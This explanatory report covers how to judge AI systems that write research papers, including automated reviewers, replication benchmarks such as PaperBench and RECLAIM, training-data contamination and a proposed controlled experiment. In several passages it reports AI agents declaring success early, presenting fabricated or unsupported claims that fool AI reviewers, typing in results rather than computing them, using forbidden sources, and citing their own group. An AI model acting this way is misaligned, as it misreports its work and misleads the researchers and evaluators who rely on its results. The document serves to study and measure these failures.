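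Under the new rules, all authors must be human, each can submit at most five papers, and the papers are public and carry the authors' names. Every paper also needs a video of 20 to 30 minutes in which at least one author appears on screen and explains the work. AI can help with the slides but can't give the talk. Reviewers don't have to watch the video, but STOC's *Author Video Instructions* allow them to reject a paper for a poor talk, whatever its technical merits.

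It is sensible for a conference to require a presenter who understands the paper, because people come to hear talks and ask questions. But this requirement makes acceptance harder to use as a measure of an AI system, because a correct and important paper could be rejected if no person understands it well enough to present it.

The committee also wanted to limit submissions. STOC had received about 800 in each of the previous two years, and the committee expected 1,200 to 1,600 for 2027. STOC's public list has 1,665. At ICLR, submissions tripled to about 60,000, even though ICLR had limited authors to 20 papers each, or one paper if they had never published at a major AI conference. If referees have less time for each paper, their decisions may become noisier, and acceptance rates from different years will be harder to compare.

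### Automated review

An AI reviewer can score every paper a system writes, at little cost and by the same standard each time. The AI Scientist's automated reviewer is one of the few whose developers tested it against conference decisions made after its training data ended. Lu and colleagues measured its balanced accuracy at 0.66 on ICLR papers from 2025. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of accepted papers that the reviewer also accepted and the share of rejected papers that it also rejected, so random guessing would score about 0.5.

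For comparison, they used the NeurIPS 2021 experiment. The human figures below match what one gets by treating one committee's decisions as correct and counting the other's disagreements as errors:

| | Balanced accuracy | Bad papers accepted | Good papers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated reviewer, 2025 papers | 0.66 | 52% | 17% |
| Human committee | 0.66 | 17% | 52% |

The human committee and the automated reviewer have the same balanced accuracy, but the committee rejects half of the good papers, while the automated reviewer accepts half of the bad ones. An author who mainly wants to avoid unfair rejections might prefer the automated reviewer. Accepting bad papers is the worse error, however, when judging whether an AI system writes good ones, especially if good papers are rare.

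Suppose the automated reviewer reads 100 papers. In the 2025 sample, 44% had been accepted by the conference. If 44 of the 100 are good, it accepts 83% of those and 52% of the other 56. If only 10 are good, it accepts 83% of the 10 and 52% of the other 90:

| | 44 good papers in 100 | 10 good papers in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Good papers accepted | 36.5 | 8.3 |
| Bad papers accepted | 29.1 | 46.8 |
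| Chance that an accepted paper is good | 56% | 15% |

In the second case, the reviewer accepts 55 papers, and about 47 of them are bad. With the human committee's error rates, the chance that an accepted paper is good would be 69% in the first case and 24% in the second. These figures are rough because the 52% has a margin of error of 10 points, and very bad papers may be easier to reject than those in the test. "Good" here means only that ICLR accepted the paper, which is partly luck.

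Papers by AI systems may fool AI reviewers more often than the human papers in this test did. *RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026) collects several examples. In one project, AI reviewers gave a system's papers an average of 6.1 out of 10, while human reviewers gave the same papers 3.8. In another, one judge model rated 14% of AI papers comparable to human work and a different judge model rated 82% comparable. In a third, AI review accepted ten of 45 manuscripts from six systems, and human reviewers then reported fabricated or unsupported claims in 59% of their reviews of those ten. Miyai and colleagues cite earlier findings that AI reviewers can give higher scores to papers with worse fabrications.

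Automated scores are still useful for comparing versions of one system if the judge stays the same and was not used in training. Automated feedback is also useful before submission. The organisers of STOC 2026 offered authors feedback from a Gemini-based tool for finding mathematical mistakes, according to STOC's *Experimental Program*. An author can check each complaint, so a false alarm wastes only some time.

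### Running the work again

Re-running an experiment can expose invented results and broken code, which both kinds of reviewer tend to miss. To test whether AI agents can do this work, Starace, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI built *PaperBench*, a set of 20 papers that ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, selected for special presentations in 2024. An agent gets a paper and some clarifications from its authors. It can't use their code, so it has to write its own, along with a script that runs all the experiments.

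The evaluators then run this script on a fresh machine, which helps them tell computed results from numbers that the agent typed in. A judge model grades the outcome using a rubric that the team developed with one of the paper's authors. The 20 rubrics contain 8,316 requirements of three types: that the code looks correct, that the experiment runs, and that the result matches the paper's.

Each requirement is pass or fail, and the score is a weighted average. For example, a paper's main experiment might count three times as much as its ablation, with each having one requirement for writing the code, one for running it, and one for matching the paper's result. If the agent writes and runs the main experiment but gets the wrong result, it earns 2/3 for that experiment. If it writes correct code for the ablation but never runs it, it earns 1/3. The total is (3 × 2/3 + 1 × 1/3) / 4, or 58%, although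 the agent has replicated neither result.

The best agent in 2025, based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 21.0% on PaperBench. Machine-learning PhDs reached 41.4% after 48 hours, but this figure covers only three of the papers and takes the best of three attempts. OpenAI's o1 scored 26.6% on the same three papers. A cheaper version, PaperBench Code-Dev, grades the code without running it. o1 scored 43.4% on that version, but its scores correlate only weakly with those on the full test, so the two shouldn't be compared.

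Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) report in *Toward Autonomous Long-Horizon Engineering for ML Research* that the top score on the full test had risen to 33.73% by April 2026. They reached it with GLM-5, an open model, by dividing the work among specialised agents that kept their plans, logs and results in shared files. The same model scored 22.58% in a simpler scaffold, and GPT-5.5 scored 29.45% in OpenAI's Codex. The rise since 2025 is approximate because they used a newer judge model. Much stronger models have come out since their test.

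#### Newer tests

Agents have already mastered the easier task of running code that a paper's authors released. Princeton HAL's *CORE-Bench Hard* reports that the makers of CORE-Bench, which tests this skill, declared the benchmark solved after Claude Opus 4.5 did very well on it. Researchers have since built harder tests with newer papers.

For *RECLAIM*, Salunkhe and colleagues chose 100 papers from NeurIPS 2025 and fixed one number to reproduce from each, such as an accuracy of 79.42% on a set of satellite images. They sorted the papers by what the authors had released:

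| What the agent gets | What it has to do | Best agent's success |
|---|---|---|
| Code, data and trained model | Run them | 41% |
| Code and data | Train the model first | 27% |
| Data only | Write the code too | 15% |

The four models tested were not the strongest available, so these figures don't show what the best agents can do. Their failures are more informative. Failed attempts used only 29% of their computing budget on average, so most agents gave up or declared success early. In 63 of the 400 attempts, the main mistake was writing the whole method without checking any part against the paper's numbers.

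*RECLAIM* gives credit only for evidence in the logs and output files, and an agent that copies the number it reports from the paper scores zero. A language model grades the runs. Three people also graded them without seeing the model's scores, and the model's verdicts on which papers the agents had reproduced had an F1 score of 0.82 against theirs.

*PaperBenchX* (Wu, Tu and colleagues, 2026) extends beyond machine learning and covers 93 tasks from fields such as chemistry, materials science, photonics and robotics. Agents have to use each field's simulation software. GPT-6 Astra did best, with an average of 59.08% of the available credit, but it scored above 90% on only 13 tasks. On 71 of the 93 tasks, no agent reached 90%.

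GPT-6 Astra earned 73% of the credit for setting up the scientific model and 69% for running it, but only 53% for showing that the results supported the paper's claim. In a task about coupling light into a chip, it got full credit for running the simulation but 42% for the evidence, so a reader who saw only the finished simulation might have thought the task was complete.

All these tests start from a published paper, so the agent doesn't have to choose a question or decide what to claim. *NatureBench* (2026) gives agents more freedom by testing whether they can match the best published results, but the problem still comes from a paper. Success at replication is evidence of experimental skill, but a model could do well on these tests without being able to write a readable introduction.

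Evaluators can also re-run the experiments in a new AI-written paper. On alphaXiv, such checks overturned many conclusions. But if a bug leaks the test answers into a program, running it again will produce the same impressive number. To catch the bug, someone has to read the code or independently write a new version. Re-running also can't show whether the result matters, and it may cost too much for a clinical trial or a very large training run.

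### Use by other researchers

If other people build on a result, it probably matters to them. Later use can also uncover errors, because a method that works only on its inventors' test set will fail when another team tries it on other data.

Citations take years to accumulate, and the first AI-written papers to pass peer review date from 2025. Citations are also easy to misread. Researchers may cite a paper because it is famous or wrong, and the agents on alphaXiv preferred to cite their own group. A system that writes a thousand papers could cite itself thousands of times. A fair count would exclude citations from the same system and focus on papers that use the cited paper's method, data or theorem.

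Terence Tao, a Fields Medalist at UCLA, has proposed a faster test for mathematics. He told a symposium that what counts is "whether someone can give a talk about it and take questions", according to The Stanford Daily's *Stanford symposium brings together Fields medalists and AI researchers* (2026). By this standard, a proof succeeds when it helps people think more clearly about mathematics. STOC's videos are a limited version of this test that leaves out the questions.

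Other researchers also need to know how the author found the result. OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that one of their models had disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which the computer scientists Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi had proposed. Impagliazzo said afterwards that the thought process people share is often more valuable than the solution, according to The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret*. Paturi said that a company's announcement can't replace the research community's own assessment. Both are helping to organise an independent review of the companies' claims.

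### Keeping test papers out of the training data

A model can score higher on tasks based on published papers if it saw those papers in training. PaperBench blocks access to the original authors' code while the agent works, and Starace and colleagues disqualified 10 of 646 runs for using forbidden sources, but these measures can't remove what a model has already learned. A model from 2026 may have trained on a 2024 paper, its code, its reviews and blog posts about it. If the paper leaves out a learning rate, the model might reproduce the right one from its training data and get credit for good judgement.

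The obvious way to avoid contamination is to test a model only on papers that appeared after its training data ended. Lu and colleagues did this for their automated reviewer, whose balanced accuracy was 0.69 on papers from 2017 to 2024 and 0.66 on those from 2025. The drop may be due to contamination, but it is within the margin of error. Salunkhe and colleagues designed *RECLAIM* so that others can rebuild it from new conference papers every year.

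The relevant date is when a paper first appeared online, which may be many months before the conference. Wu and colleagues keep 81 of their 93 tasks secret, which prevents models from being trained on the rubrics but not on the source papers, which are public.

Dates matter even more in an experiment on research-writing data, because the added training data consists of papers. If these include the test papers, the model trained on them has an unfair advantage over the one trained on web pages. PAW-Bench avoids this by using only test papers that are later than those in the training data. But when a teacher model adds plans and explanations, its own training data must also end before the test papers appeared, or its additions could reveal information about them.

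### An experiment to isolate the effect of writing data

A direct test would start with several copies of one base model and give each the same amount of further training on different material:

- **General text**, such as web pages, to measure the effect of extra training alone.
- **Plain papers**, to measure what finished papers add.
- **Process data**, such as revision histories, editor logs and reconstructed plans.
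- **Research code**, to see whether programs help more than prose.

All the copies would then go through the same fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and work in the same scaffold with the same tools and computing budget. Keeping the scaffold the same is especially important because changing it moved GLM-5's PaperBench score by 11 points, a difference that could easily hide the effect of the training data. Each kind of training would also need several runs with different random seeds.

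This is a proposal, put together from controls that existing studies have used separately:

| Control | Used by | What it guards against |
|---|---|---|
| A base model that hasn't trained on papers | Qin and colleagues | The model already knows what the papers would teach it |
| Plain papers as a comparison for process data | Xu and colleagues | Any scientific text would have helped as much |
| One scaffold and fixed budgets | Salunkhe and colleagues | Better tools or more computing explain the gain |
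| Re-running the code on a clean machine | Starace and colleagues | Results are invented or typed in by hand |
| Experts who don't know the source | Si and colleagues | Reviewers favour one kind of author |
| Keeping every paper | Tang and colleagues | People pick the best outputs |
| Recording human help at each stage | Bianchi and colleagues | A person did the hard part |

Qin et al., Xu et al. and Weng et al. each trained models on papers with some of these controls, but none used the full set. An AI company could have run a similar experiment without publishing it.

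Each copy would do three kinds of task. In the first, all the copies write up the same finished study, so any difference between the papers comes from the writing. In the second, they get a question and do the research themselves. In the third, they get only a broad field. Experts would judge the papers without knowing which copy wrote them, and other researchers would run the code and check that it does what the paper describes. The two sets of scores should be kept separate, because a well-written paper with broken code would otherwise look average.

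To measure how much human direction the models need, experimenters could run half of the projects with no help. In the other half, a supervisor who doesn't know which training the model had could step in when necessary. The experimenters would log every intervention and its purpose, since correcting a typo should count less than rescuing a failed experiment.

The experiment would need many papers and expert reviews. If 20% of the papers from one copy hold up and 40% from another, detecting that difference reliably takes about 80 papers from each, or 320 for the four kinds of training. With three expert reviews per paper, the experiment would need 960 reviews, more than three times as many as the FARS volunteers wrote. Replacing most of the experts with AI reviewers would be cheaper, but it would reintroduce the errors the experiment is meant to avoid.

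The choice of base model is harder. The models that Qin and colleagues trained without papers are probably too small to carry out a research project, and the models that can have almost certainly trained on papers. Training a large model from scratch without papers would be best but very expensive. Even then, the developers would have to remove copies and summaries of papers from the web pages and code in the training data.

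If the copy trained on code ran better experiments than the copy trained on papers, that would suggest that a system learns more about research from code than from papers. We could conclude that process data make a system more autonomous only if they reduced interventions without lowering the quality of the papers.
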